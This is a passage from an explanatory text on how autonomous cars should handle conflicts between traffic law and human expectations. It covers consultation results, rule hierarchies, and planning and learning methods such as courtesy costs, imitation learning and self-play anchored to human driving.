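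In response to the worry that its cars stop unexpectedly, Waymo says on its website that its figures include crashes in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo. But to match police records, its comparison with human drivers includes only crashes in which something touched the Waymo. If a Waymo stops for no apparent reason, and the driver behind it stops in time but is hit by a second driver, the crash won't count towards Waymo's rate, even though the Waymo helped to cause it. Police data also leave out human drivers who cause crashes without contact, so the omission distorts the comparison only if AVs cause such crashes more often than human drivers do.

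If the second driver also stops in time, no crash is recorded. But both people were frightened, and one of them may keep her distance from AVs afterwards or try to overtake the next one she meets. Waymo's pedestrian figures, which show 7 injury crashes against an expected 93, would also not include the family that jumped back from a self-driving car at the kerb.

Crash records also leave out blocked traffic. On the night of the San Francisco power cut, a Waymo that stood at a junction for several minutes would not have added to the company's crash rate unless someone ran into it. The crash rate also doesn't measure the conduct that led California to take Waymo's cars off the freeways. Cars that drove into closed freeway lanes in the autumn of 2026 without hitting anything would not have added to it, and Waymo's comparison excludes freeways anyway.

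Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every AV company to report its mileage by month and place. That would allow the same comparison for Waymo's competitors, but only of crashes. A company could also count how often drivers behind its cars have to brake hard and how many minutes its stationary cars block a lane, though federal crash reports don't require either figure.

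## Deciding what to do when correctness and expectation conflict

Some of the time autonomous cars spend blocking lanes probably results from obeying the law. If a car is stuck behind a stopped truck on a street with a solid centre line, it can wait, as the rule requires, or go round, as the drivers behind it expect. Someone at the company has to decide which the whole fleet will do.

Most people who have thought about this conflict hold one of three positions: the car should always obey the written rule, it should drive as local people do, or it should obey by default and depart from a rule only for a stated reason and within limits.

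### Pavements, speed limits and crowds

In late 2018 the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend changes to the law, held a public consultation on this problem in Britain. They asked whether a developer could ever program a car to mount the pavement (the sidewalk), to exceed the speed limit within the tolerances that police already allow, or to "edge through" pedestrians, so that someone who didn't move would face some chance of injury. The counts below come from the analysis of responses on the Scottish Law Commission's website.

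| May the car... | Responses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| mount the pavement to let an emergency vehicle pass? | 124 | 70 said yes (56%) |
| mount the pavement to avoid a collision? | 124 | 64 said yes (52%) |
| mount the pavement to keep traffic moving? | 124 | 46 said yes (37%) |
| exceed the speed limit within tolerances? | 123 | About 60 said never, and about as many said sometimes |
| edge through pedestrians? | 125 | About 60 were strongly against, and about 30 argued for it, mostly with conditions |

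The manoeuvre is the same in the first three rows, but support falls as the reason for it gets weaker. Many respondents evidently cared why a car would break a rule as well as whether it did.

Mounting the pavement to avoid a collision got slightly less support than doing so to let an ambulance by, even though it sounds like a better reason, and the practical objections to it are stronger. A car can creep onto the kerb for an ambulance, and one transport body suggested a limit of about 5 km/h. But a car that swerves to avoid a crash reaches the pavement at speed, and its sensors may not have detected someone coming out of a shop. Transport Systems Catapult, an innovation centre, said that swerving would very rarely be the best option on a 30 mph street.

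The respondents were insurers, developers, police officers, charities and individuals who chose to write in, so the percentages don't measure public opinion. The answers also depended on who ran the poll and whom they asked, and each group was most protective of the space it uses itself. The RAC, a motoring organisation, polled 2,201 motorists, and 85% would let an AV exceed the speed limit for safety, 75% to avoid braking sharply at the start of a lower limit, and 68% to keep traffic flowing. In a much smaller poll by Disability Equality Scotland, 80% said an AV should never mount the pavement.

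The Commissions did not answer yes or no to any of the three questions. They concluded that a digital highway code could not set a precise rule for every situation, because nobody can foresee them all. They suggested a forum in which developers and regulators would work out how existing rules apply to AVs, including when a car may cross a white line or mount the pavement. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *Summary of law commission recommendations*, their final report in January 2022 kept the idea of a forum, which would make recommendations to the government. The legal test in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves room for occasional breaches without listing which ones.

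### Always obeying the written rule

London's Metropolitan Police told the Commissions that developers should always program a vehicle to obey all relevant law, and that any deviation should be left to the person in the driving seat. A driverless taxi has no such person, so this would effectively ban it from deviating.

The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS), a road-safety charity, made the fullest case for requiring AVs to obey the law. It argued that speed limits exist for good reasons and that it would be wrong to let AVs do what is illegal for human drivers. It added that a manufacturer that deliberately programmed a car to break the law would struggle to escape liability after a crash.

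If AVs are allowed to speed slightly, they may do so routinely. British police guidance has allowed for 10% plus 2 mph before enforcement, which makes 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. Phil Goodwin, a transport professor, pointed out that such tolerances were meant for inaccurate speedometers and short lapses of attention, which AVs shouldn't have. Transport Systems Catapult feared that any tolerance would become the new limit as manufacturers competed for customers. This is likely even without competition, because a planner that scores better for arriving sooner will keep to 35 mph wherever its engineers allow it, while a person goes over 30 only now and then. A car at 35 mph carries 36% more kinetic energy than one at 30.

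Strictly obeying traffic law can also cause problems. Much of the written law isn't precise enough to follow mechanically. The law firm Burges Salmon noted that road traffic legislation often makes exceptions for "reasonable cause", which can involve very complicated decisions. A car that never leaves the carriageway may hold up an ambulance. Obeying the law can also add risk when other drivers don't. Transport Canada, the Canadian transport ministry, argued that speed differences between vehicles travelling in the same direction can contribute to crashes, so it might be reasonable to let an AV exceed the limit by 5 or 10 km/h in mixed traffic.

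PACTS's partial answer was that a well-designed car should avoid situations where it would need to speed. Another respondent, the contractor Amey, imagined an AV overtaking a lorry on a two-lane motorway and detecting a broken-down lorry ahead in its own lane. Amey thought the AV might have to speed up to get past in time. In most such cases, though, the car could brake and drop back behind the moving lorry. A planner that searches early enough can often find a lawful alternative.

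### Driving as local people do

The insurer Direct Line argued that most human drivers would mount a pavement in certain situations, and that AVs should be free to do the same. This position is appealing because other people can predict a car that drives as humans do. Following human practice also settles questions that the law leaves open, such as which of two stopped cars should go first.

But drivers also speed and pass cyclists too closely. Cyclists who have learned to expect close passes have not agreed to them, just as Black pedestrians in Portland have not agreed to wait longer to cross. Norbury's *Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety (PACTS) Response to the Law Commissions* sets out the charity's policy that AVs must make pedestrians and cyclists *feel* safe, and so must not pass them closely or at speed except in an emergency. A car trained to match local habits would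 fail that requirement in most cities.

There is also no single local habit to copy, as the split votes on many pairs of videos showed. And a large fleet would become part of local practice. If thousands of AVs drive at 35 mph because everyone else does, the drivers around them have one more reason to do the same. Mills & Reeve, another law firm, compared making AVs emulate human drivers to designing the first motor cars to behave like horses.

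Suryana and colleagues report that one of the 18 specialists in the Delft interviews wanted AVs to follow the law at roundabouts even where human drivers routinely ignore it. The same specialist thought an AV should match the speed of surrounding traffic, even if that meant departing from the posted limit, when sticking to the limit would increase risk. These answers seem to conflict because human drivers commonly break both rules, but only the departure from the speed limit had a safety reason.

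Local practice is still useful to an engineer. A car has to predict that oncoming drivers will speed, whether or not it speeds itself. When several actions are lawful, it may as well choose the one people expect.

### Cars that always give way

A more practical argument for human-like driving is that people will take advantage of a car that always gives way. Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planning scholar, analysed this in 2018 as a game of chicken at a crosswalk. He concluded that pedestrians could step out in front of cautious AVs with impunity, which would slow the AVs down but might also make neighbourhoods better for walking.

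A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. A pedestrian gains 1 point by crossing ahead of a car and loses 1,000 if it hits her. Waiting is worth 0. If the car fails to stop with probability *r*, then:

value of crossing = (1 − *r*) × 1 − *r* × 1,000 = 1 − 1,001*r*

The more reliably a car stops, the less reason a pedestrian has to wait for it. She crosses whenever *r*, the chance that the car fails to stop, is below about 1 in 1,000. She therefore waits for a human driver who fails to stop 1 time in 500, but crosses in front of an AV that fails 1 time in a million.

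In his response to the Commissions, Charles Fox, who studies the game theory of encounters between AVs and pedestrians, concluded from this that a vehicle would make no progress unless it could make a "credible threat" to hit people or penalize them in some other way. The vehicle would carry out the threat extremely rarely, but its software would need some small probability of doing so.

In the example, that probability would have to be about 1 in 1,000. The problem is that people who understand the threat stay on the kerb, so the people hit are those who haven't noticed the car, can't see it or are too young to know better. If 100 such people step out each day in a city, a probability of 1 in 1,000 means that one of them is hit every ten days on average.

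Fox's other option, a milder penalty, works as well in the model and harms nobody. Suppose the pedestrian loses 2 points when the car sounds its horn. Crossing is then worth, on average, 1 point minus twice the chance of a blast, so a car that sounds its horn more than half the time deters her. Apollo Vehicle Safety, an engineering consultancy, suggested increasingly strident alerts or even a spray of water, though only to provoke debate. It also distinguished edging forward to encourage people to give way from deliberately touching anyone. The Freight Transport Association would accept edging through people who were moving and could step aside, but not through people standing still.

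Several respondents wanted to make it an offence to obstruct an AV. Others objected that this would turn walking in the road into a crime, and a group of rights-of-way managers noted that most rural roads have no pavement.

It is unclear how often people would exploit a cautious car. In the virtual-reality junction, the AV that always yielded still went first about a quarter of the time, but each driver met it only about four times, which is hardly enough to learn a habit. When people do exploit a cautious car, the main loss is its passengers' time. Saving time may justify edging forward to claim a turn, as Google's cars learned to do, but it doesn't justify programming in a chance of hitting someone.

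### Departing from a rule for a stated reason

The RAC Foundation, a transport research charity, observed that the public already accepts a hierarchy of rules. People drive onto an empty pavement to avoid a child, or pull into a bus lane to let an ambulance through, and few would want them punished. Singapore's 2019 guidance for AVs, *Technical Reference 68*, similarly treats road rules as a hierarchy, with safety first and traffic flow second. One of its examples is crossing double white lines to pass an illegally parked car. Waymo's cars now do much the same around stopped trucks.

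Companies could use traffic flow to justify almost any breach of the rules, because almost any breach helps traffic flow a little and they have a commercial interest in thinking so. Transport for West Midlands, a regional authority, therefore wanted the law to define when a vehicle may mount the pavement, and suggested treating each occasion as a reportable event that an independent body could investigate.

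A departure from the law is much easier to defend if someone who answers to the public has approved it in advance. Tesla's rolling stop had a stated purpose, a top speed and a list of conditions, but the regulator still objected. Those limits were not enough, because Tesla had granted itself the exception.

This third position seems the best of the three, but applying it requires ranking the reasons and deciding how much of one to give up for another.

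### Ranking the rules

A rulebook is a set of driving rules ranked by priority. Each rule has a violation score that is zero if a trajectory follows the rule and rises with the severity of the breach. The *ScenicRules* benchmark, by Chang and colleagues, includes 19 such rules. It scores a collision by the kinetic energy involved and insufficient clearance by the largest shortfall in distance.

If every rule has its own rank, software compares two trajectories like this:

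1. Work out both violation scores on the highest rule.
2. If they differ, choose the trajectory with the lower score and stop.
3. If they are equal, move down to the next rule and repeat.

A car behind the stopped truck might have three rules, in order of priority: avoid collisions, stay on the correct side of the road, and make progress. If the road is clear, waiting and going round do equally well on the first rule. Waiting does better on the second, so the third has no effect and the car waits however long the truck stays. If the engineers swap the last two rules, the car goes round at once, even to save a second. Neither order makes the car wait a minute and then go round. To get that behaviour, the engineers would have to add a rule such as "don't block the lane for more than a minute" and rank it above staying on the correct side.

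Rules can also share a rank or have no ranking relative to each other, so 19 rules have more than 10^35 possible orders, too many for anyone to consider. Chang and colleagues therefore sort the rules into seven groups and rank the groups, which leaves 5,040 strict orders. Their default order is immediate safety, keeping to the road and the correct side of it, rules such as clearance that make driving safer, predictability to others, precautions against possible future risks, and finally progress and comfort. A team can change the order to suit the context. It might rank progress above staying on the correct side for an ambulance on duty, or move predictability up for a car in dense traffic.

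The benchmark also gives each trajectory a single error value. Each broken rule adds 2^*m*, where *m* is the number of rules ranked below it. In one four-rule example the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1, so hitting something and leaving too little room on the right gives an error of 8 + 1 = 9. Breaking all three lower rules gives an error of 6, less than the 8 for a collision alone.

Chang and colleagues' default order, which was not trained on the Reasonable Crowd judgments, picked the trajectory that people preferred 80.9% of the time, close to the median annotator's 84%. Adjusting thresholds, such as how much clearance counts as enough, raised the figure to 81.8%, and choosing a separate order of groups for each traffic scenario raised it to 86%. Some of that last gain may be luck, since each scenario had only about 18 pairs of trajectories on which to base the choice.

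The default order put clearance above predictability, so it favoured swerving in the scenario where pedestrians crowded the car and most annotators wanted the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues suggest that people care who caused the lack of space. The pedestrians had walked up to the car, and a rule that measures only distance treats this the same as a car driving up to pedestrians.

The exact wording of a rule also mattered. The default rule requires the whole car to be on the correct side of the road. When the researchers checked only the car's centre point, the preferred trajectory changed in 69 pairs and agreement fell to 79%. A team that says its cars "stay on the correct side" still has to decide whether one wheel over the line breaks the rule.

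These results provide little evidence about cases like the stopped truck. The comparison left out progress and comfort, so it didn't test whether people would prioritize making progress over obeying a rule.

### Tracking human reasons

Philosophers have also approached the problem through *meaningful human control*, an idea from the debate about automated weapons. Critics of those weapons feared that machines would do serious wrong with nobody responsible for it. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out a theory with two conditions for such control. The "tracking" condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the people involved. The "tracing" condition requires some suitably informed person to be answerable for that behaviour.

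A driverless car can meet the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the passenger's wish to arrive, the cyclist's wish for space and the lawmaker's purpose behind a road marking. Having a person in the driving seat doesn't guarantee that a car meets it. The condition rules out ignoring anyone's reasons entirely, but it doesn't determine how to weigh them.

In the Delft interviews, Suryana and colleagues asked the specialists what an AV should consider when planning a manoeuvre. They sorted the answers into 13 kinds of reason, including legal compliance, safety, fairness, efficiency, comfort, local norms and the environment.

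The same kind of reason often supported different decisions. In the double-yellow-line case, some specialists cited safety as a reason to stay behind the cyclist, while others cited it as a reason to pass, because a slow car disrupts the traffic behind it. Beliefs about the law also mattered. One specialist expected the AV to overtake because, as they understood it, British law allows drivers to pass a cyclist travelling below 10 mph.

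Suryana and colleagues drew three guidelines from the answers. Safety always comes first. When following rules strictly conflicts with values such as comfort, efficiency or the environment, the car should do what is practical, as long as safety is fully maintained. Obeying the law remains the default, with carefully limited exceptions when it conflicts with something more important.

The proviso about safety matters most, and it is hard to apply. Driving in the oncoming lane always adds some risk, so if "fully maintained" means no added risk, the car may never cross the line. If it allows a very small added risk, someone has to decide how small. The guidelines also came from AV specialists, and a group of cyclists might have ranked comfort and efficiency differently.

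### Four ways past a cyclist

Some of the same researchers went on to turn tracking into a number. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, score a trajectory by how well it serves each party:

score = balance term × (*w*₁ × policymaker + *w*₂ × driver + *w*₃ × cyclist)

The weights *w* add up to 1. Each party's score is an average over every moment of the trajectory and ranges from 0 to 1.

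In one example, an AV on a rural road with a 30 km/h limit catches up with a cyclist riding at 5 km/h. A no-passing line runs down the middle, and there is no oncoming traffic. The AV can pass the cyclist with a small, medium or large gap, or it can stay behind. The policymaker wants it to keep to its lane, the driver (in effect the passenger) wants to save time, and the cyclist wants space and doesn't want a car close behind her.

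With equal weights, the pass with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. This is an odd result for a method meant to respect the cyclist, but it follows from the formulas. Each party's score falls exponentially at the same rate of 0.2, whether per metre over the line, per metre too close to the cyclist, or per second of following after patience runs out. Ten seconds of unwelcome following therefore multiplies the cyclist's score by 0.14, while passing one metre too close multiplies it by only 0.82 for as long as it lasts.

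The next table applies these formulas to an invented 20-second stretch. Passing takes 4 seconds, and the driver and the cyclist have both just run out of patience. The close pass goes 1 metre over the line and comes 1 metre nearer than the cyclist would like. The wide pass goes 2 metres over the line and gives her all the space she wants.

| | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
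| **Close pass** | 0.964 | 0.938 | 0.913 | 0.938 |
| **Wide pass** | 0.934 | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.936 |
| **Stay behind** | 1.000 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.497 |

Staying behind scores poorly because time spent following counts against it twice, once for the driver and once for the cyclist, while the breach of the law is too brief to affect the average much. Treating the line as absolute, by setting the policymaker's score to zero for every moment the car is over it, would lower the close pass's score only to 0.883. Staying behind would score highest in this example only if the policymaker had about 95% of the weight.

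The close pass scores higher than the wide one because the formula multiplies the cyclist's score for space by her score for patience. This means her space counts for less the longer a car has been following her, which nobody would defend as a principle. If she and the driver had not yet lost any patience, the wide pass would score higher, by 0.978 to 0.976.

The score for space also never reaches zero. If the cyclist wants 2 metres, a car touching her still scores 0.67 for that moment, and averaging over time reduces the penalty further. A team could fix both faults by rejecting any trajectory that passes too close before scoring the rest. Several cycling and walking groups asked the Law Commissions for a fixed minimum passing distance, which would provide the cutoff.

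The balance term is there to stop a team from ignoring one of the parties. It compares the weights with an ideal, usually equal shares:

balance = (1 − typical deviation from the ideal weights ÷ length of the ideal weights) × smallest ratio of a weight to its ideal

The typical deviation is the root mean square, and the length is the square root of the sum of squares. For weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the deviation is 0.189, the length is 0.577 and the smallest ratio is 0.6. Dividing the deviation by the length gives 0.327, so the result is (1 − 0.327) × 0.6, or about 0.404. Suryana and colleagues report 0.487, which is the result without that division.

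Neither the slip nor the balance term changes which trajectory is chosen. The balance term depends only on the weights, so it multiplies all four scores by the same number. But if one party has no weight, every score becomes zero and the method can't rank the trajectories.

Suryana and colleagues say that their method exposes tensions and does not endorse breaking the law. They also acknowledge that equal weights are an assumption, and that police may see compliance as all or nothing. The score is helpful for exposing tensions because anyone can see which formula produced a bad answer, but it would be a poor way to decide how a vehicle should drive.

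The default rulebook leads to the opposite decision. It ranks staying on the correct side above progress, so the AV follows the cyclist for as long as she stays on the road. One kilometre takes 12 minutes at 5 km/h and 2 minutes at 30 km/h. The score penalizes crossing the line too lightly, while under the rulebook no amount of saved time can justify crossing it. Most people would probably want the AV to pass wide when the road is clear, but neither method produces that decision without changes.

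### An order of questions for a design team

A team can settle many conflicts before it has to weigh anything. The cyclist on the rural road serves as the example here.

1. Does the law really forbid what people expect? There may be an exception, or an officer may be directing traffic. If the expected action is lawful and safe, there is no conflict.
2. Who expects it, and do they approve of it or only predict it? The passenger and the drivers behind want the AV to pass. The cyclist may want it gone, but not at the price of a close pass.
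3. Would another lawful action meet most of the need? The AV could drop back to give the cyclist room, take another road or pull over to let the queue go by.
4. Who would bear the extra risk, and for what? Here the cyclist and any oncoming driver would bear it, mostly to save other people's time. The weaker the reason, the less risk it can justify.
5. Can the team write limits that the car is able to check? Suppose the AV passes at 30 km/h and has to gain 25 metres on the cyclist. That takes 3.6 seconds, in which it covers 30 metres. An oncoming car at the speed limit also covers 30, so the AV needs to see at least 60 metres of clear road. If oncoming drivers tend to do 60 km/h there, it needs 90, plus a margin in both cases.
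6. What happens once every car does this every day and people have learned to expect it? Cyclists may start to avoid the road, or other drivers may follow the AV across the line without looking.
7. Has anyone outside the company agreed to the exception? If not, the car should obey the rule while the company asks the regulator to change it.
8. How will the team find out that it was wrong? The car should record each departure from a rule and the reason for it, and someone other than the engineers who wrote the exception should review the records.

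## Building human expectations into driving software

A team might decide that its cars may cross a solid line to pass a cyclist if they leave 2 metres of space and can see 90 metres of clear road. The planner still has to turn that decision into steering and braking in thousands of scenes the team never discussed, and people nearby should be able to predict the result. Engineers have tried four main approaches: adding other people's interests to the planner's objective, training the car to copy human drivers, training it among copies of itself while keeping its behaviour close to human habits, and adjusting a trained system to people's stated preferences.

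### A charge for inconveniencing others

A planner that counts only its own delay and discomfort will cut in front of another driver if it predicts that she will brake in time. The better its predictions, the smaller the gaps it can use. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, argue that this kind of progress was turning timid cars into pushy ones. They propose charging the car for the trouble it causes:

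total = car's own cost + λ × inconvenience

inconvenience = other driver's cost − her cost in a baseline case (or zero, if that is negative)

Engineers choose λ, the weight on courtesy. Here is an invented merge in which the other driver's cost is 3 if nobody disturbs her.

| Merge | Car's own cost | Her cost | Inconvenience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In front, small gap | 4 | 9 | 6 | 4 + 6λ |
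| In front, large gap | 5 | 6 | 3 | 5 + 3λ |
| Behind her | 8 | 3 | 0 | 8 |

When λ is zero, the car squeezes in ahead of the human driver. It leaves the larger gap once λ passes 1/3 and merges behind her once λ passes 1. Sun and colleagues saw similar behaviour in simulation, on roads at one-tenth scale. When the human driver started at 0.85 metres a second, a higher λ produced a larger gap in front of her. When she started at 0.9 metres a second, the courteous car slowed down and merged behind her.

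The baseline for measuring inconvenience matters as much as λ. Suppose a driver wants to turn right onto a road where an AV is approaching from her left. If the baseline is a road without the AV, the AV causes her wait, and a courteous AV slows to let her out. If the baseline is an AV that keeps its current speed, she would have had to wait anyway, so the AV doesn't inconvenience her by going first. Sun and colleagues got both results from the same formula.

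Most drivers expect a car that has priority to carry on. Slowing to let a waiting driver out is generous, but she may hesitate to accept, and the driver behind the AV has no reason to expect it to slow. One family jumped back from the kerb when a car they had waved on stopped for them. A courtesy term measures how much the car inconveniences other people, which is different from how much it surprises them.

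The method needs an estimate of other drivers' cost functions. Engineers usually infer these from recorded driving through inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the cost function that would make the drivers' actual choices the best available. When Sun and colleagues did this with highway recordings, a model with a courtesy term matched the real trajectories significantly better than one without, so human drivers apparently show one another some courtesy too.

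The simulation was easier than real driving, though. The planner had an exact model of the other driver's preferences, looked only one second ahead, and assumed she would react to the car but never try to influence it. It is also courteous only to people the engineers include in its formula, and they could easily overlook the driver behind.

### Social value orientation

A courtesy term changes how the AV treats other drivers. The AV also has to guess how considerate they will be in return. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, borrowed a measure from psychology for this. *Social value orientation* is the weight a person puts on someone else's outcome relative to her own, expressed as an angle φ:

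utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other's reward

A driver with an angle of −45° is competitive and gains from the other person's loss. At 0° the driver is egoistic and ignores the other person's reward. At 45° the driver is prosocial and counts both rewards equally, and at 90° the driver is purely altruistic.

In one example, an AV is waiting to turn left across the path of an oncoming car. If the oncoming driver keeps going, she gets 5 points and the AV gets 0. If she slows to let it turn, she gets 3 and the AV gets 4. An egoistic driver counts only her own points, so she compares 5 with 3 and keeps going. A prosocial driver weights both her own points and the AV's by 0.71, so she compares 0.71 × 5, or about 3.5, with 0.71 × 7, or about 4.9, and slows down. The choice switches from keeping going to slowing down at a social value orientation angle of about 27°.

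The AV can't measure her angle directly, so it predicts a trajectory for each of several angles and picks the angle whose trajectory best fits how she is moving. It then looks for a Nash equilibrium between its plan and hers. Safety requirements are constraints on the AV's plan, not terms in the utility.

Schwarting and colleagues tested the predictions on 92 recorded merges from US Highway 101. Compared with a model that predicted each driver separately, treating the merge as a game between egoists cut the error by 5%, using the best fixed angle cut it by 18%, and updating the angle during the merge cut it by 25%. Merging drivers were more competitive than those already in the lane.

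These figures measure how well a car can predict people. Schwarting and colleagues expect that a car with human-like rewards will also be easier for people to predict. This is plausible, but a test on old recordings can't confirm it. The single angle also has to account for everything the other driver does. If she doesn't slow down, she may be selfish, or she may not have noticed the AV. An AV that attributes her behavior to selfishness will wait when perhaps it should flash its lights.

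### Expected behaviour within a limit

Unlike the previous two methods, explicable policy search asks people what they expect. A policy here is a trained rule that picks an action for every situation the car can be in. *Explicable Policy Search* (Gong and Zhang, 2022) looks for the policy with the highest sum of the reward the car's engineers defined and a weighted score for how closely the car's likely trajectories match the ones people expect. To learn these expectations, Gong and Zhang show people pairs of clips and ask which is more expected.

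They tried it on a simulated highway in sleet, where the car ahead suddenly slows. Of 14 people who gave usable answers, 12 believed that braking would work well on the slippery road, which was wrong. Eleven others then rated three policies out of ten:

- The policy that maximised only the engineers' reward swerved into the next lane at once. It averaged 5.0.
- The policy trained only on people's expectations braked and stayed in its lane, and came dangerously close to the car ahead. It averaged 5.9.
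- The combined policy braked first and then changed lanes. It averaged 7.6.

Eleven raters is very few, but the pattern is encouraging. People misjudged the road, and a car that only did what they expected would have risked a crash. The combined policy first braked as they expected, then drove appropriately for the sleet.

However, a weighted total doesn't limit how much the car will give up to avoid surprising people. In the passenger's lane change, the gradual plan was only 2 points worse for the vehicle than the sharp one. But if the weight is 0.4 and a manoeuvre surprises people by 50 points, the planner will accept a plan up to 20 points worse for the vehicle to avoid it. Gong and Zhang's formula also contains an odd bonus for situations with unpredictable outcomes, where the car's own choices stand out less, so taken literally it would reward driving on ice.

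Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025), in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, replace the weight with limits. Their method looks for the most expected policy that meets two conditions:

expected reward ≥ best achievable reward − δ

expected safety cost ≤ a fixed limit

Engineers choose δ, the most performance they are willing to lose. In the lane change, a δ of 1 keeps the sharp manoeuvre and a δ of 2 allows the gradual one, however surprised the passenger is. A product team would find δ much easier to discuss than a weight, since people who have never seen the code can understand giving up two seconds to seem normal.

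The search can fail to find a policy that meets both conditions. The safety limit also holds only on average. If the limit is one near miss per 1,000 trips, a car can meet it and still have a near miss on 1 in 10 trips through one junction, as long as only 1 trip in 100 uses that junction.

### Copying human drivers

In imitation learning, engineers record people driving and train a network to give a high probability to whatever each driver did next, without defining costs or rewards. Training minimises the average of −log(probability of the driver's actual action), so a network scores best when it chooses each action as often as the recorded drivers did.

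A network trained to imitate human drivers learns their bad habits along with their good ones. At the Connecticut stop signs, roughly 24% of drivers stopped fully, 71% rolled and 5% didn't stop. A network that reproduces those shares has an average loss of 0.74, while one that stops fully 98% of the time and splits the remainder between the other two has a loss of 3.5. Training therefore pushes the car towards rolling. The loss formula makes no distinction between tailgating and edging forward to claim a turn, which helps everybody at the junction. In Portland, a network trained on camera images might well learn to yield less often to Black pedestrians.

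Engineers can choose which drivers their software learns to imitate. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) uses only recordings of Waymo's own vehicles driven by experts, partly because there was no way to verify how well the surrounding drivers drove. This presumably removes many bad habits, but it probably removes some local customs too. For example, a professional test driver in Pittsburgh may not follow the local custom of letting the first oncoming car turn left.

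A network that closely imitates human drivers can still drive badly. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained an imitation network on 30 minutes of driving until it matched the recorded action 97–99% of the time. In new scenes, it reached its destination only 44% of the time. At 98% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 80 steps without an error is 0.98⁸⁰, or about 20%. Most errors are harmless, but each puts the car slightly off the human driver's path, and as these deviations add up, the recordings contain less and less guidance about what to do next.

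The recordings also had errors. When Cornelisse and Vinitsky replayed the human drivers' actions in the simulator, the cars left the road more than 12% of the time.

Cornelisse and colleagues found that an imitation model called SMART collided much less often when it was trained on more data. In tests among recorded traffic, it ran into something ahead of it in 12.5% of scenes after training on 30 minutes of driving, 3.3% after 30 hours and 1.6% after 52 days, though the 52-day model also had some extra training in simulation. But when copies of the 52-day model controlled every vehicle, 6.1% of the vehicles collided. The model had learned how people drive around other people, and its copies got into situations that are rare among human drivers.

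### Self-play with a human anchor

In *self-play*, a network learns by driving among copies of itself in simulation. It starts by moving at random, gets rewards for arriving and penalties for crashing, and improves along with the copies. It needs no recordings of people's choices and can practise for decades of simulated time.

Copies of the same driving software can settle on any convention that works among themselves, whether or not people follow it, as Lerer and Peysakhovich's simulated drivers did with the side of the road. Because the copies react equally fast and can predict each other's actions, they can also pass each other with so little room that a person would be terrified.

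Driving software trained by reinforcement learning, or training by reward, also tends to hurry, because the method usually discounts later rewards. At a discount of 1% per tenth of a second, the same reward is worth 30% more if the car arrives after 3.8 seconds instead of 6.4. Human drivers want to be on time, but few try to arrive 2.6 seconds sooner.

One remedy is to write rewards for everything that people take for granted. Cornelisse and colleagues point to GIGAFLOW, a 2025 self-play system that drove naturally and cautiously but needed nine separately tuned reward terms, along with randomised training conditions. The alternative is an *anchor*: a network trained by imitation, which engineers freeze and then use as a reference. During self-play, the new network pays a penalty for choosing differently from the anchor in the same situation:

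penalty = sum over all actions of *h* × ln(*h* ÷ *p*)

Here *h* is the probability that the anchor gives to an action and *p* is the probability that the new network gives to it. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose that at some junction the anchor goes 20% of the time and waits 80%. A network that goes 90% of the time has a penalty of 1.36, while one that goes 30% of the time has a penalty of 0.03. The network can still depart from the anchor where that earns enough reward, for example by not driving off the road.

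The penalty is heavy for leaving out a human habit, even a bad one, but light for adding strange behavior, unless that behavior causes a crash. A network that never goes would face an infinite penalty, but the penalty is only 0.11 for one that reverses 10% of the time, which the anchor never does, and otherwise goes and waits in the same proportions as the anchor.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky's 2024 study was the starting point. They used 30 minutes of human driving in 200 scenes. In those training scenes, with copies of the same software driving the other cars, they reported that their anchored cars reached their goals 93% of the time and collided 3% of the time. In 10,000 new scenes among recorded human traffic, the anchored cars reached their goals 76% of the time and collided 15% of the time, against 67% and 27% for cars trained by self-play alone. Anchoring nearly halved the collision rate,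 but both rates are far too high for use on real roads.

### Twenty billion steps

The 2024 method needed five days for 140 million training steps. By June 2026, much faster simulators let Cornelisse and colleagues run 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. Each car got a reward of +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. The team trained anchors on 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of human driving, then tested the resulting networks in 10,000 scenes that weren't used in training.

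| Method | Human driving used | At-fault collisions among recorded humans | Collisions among copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 9.5% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 6.1% |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 0.0% |

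Training on half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and 60 times as much data did not reduce them further. The remaining crashes were also milder. Cars trained by self-play alone had 213 at-fault collisions, and in about 50 of them (23%) the car's speed changed by more than 15 mph. Cars anchored to the human data had 62 at-fault collisions, of which about 1 (2%) was that severe.

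However, the overall success rate hardly changed, with cars from both methods finishing about 97% of their trips without colliding or leaving the road. The collision rate, including cases where a recorded car drove into the AV, fell only from 2.7% to 2.0%, while the anchored cars left the road in 1.4% of scenes, compared with 0.6% for the other cars. The anchor changed the kind of failure more than the number, though most people would prefer a wheel over the road edge to a severe crash.

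The anchored cars drove more like people. They left larger gaps, yielded at junctions and took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 for cars trained by self-play alone. At any given moment, the self-play cars were typically 13.3 metres ahead of or behind the human driver's position on the route, compared with 5.6 metres for the anchored cars. On a standard realism score, which compares features such as speed, acceleration and distance to other objects with those in the recordings, self-play alone scored 0.680 and anchored self-play scored 0.725. The 52-day imitation model scored highest, at 0.755, but crashed more than the anchored cars.

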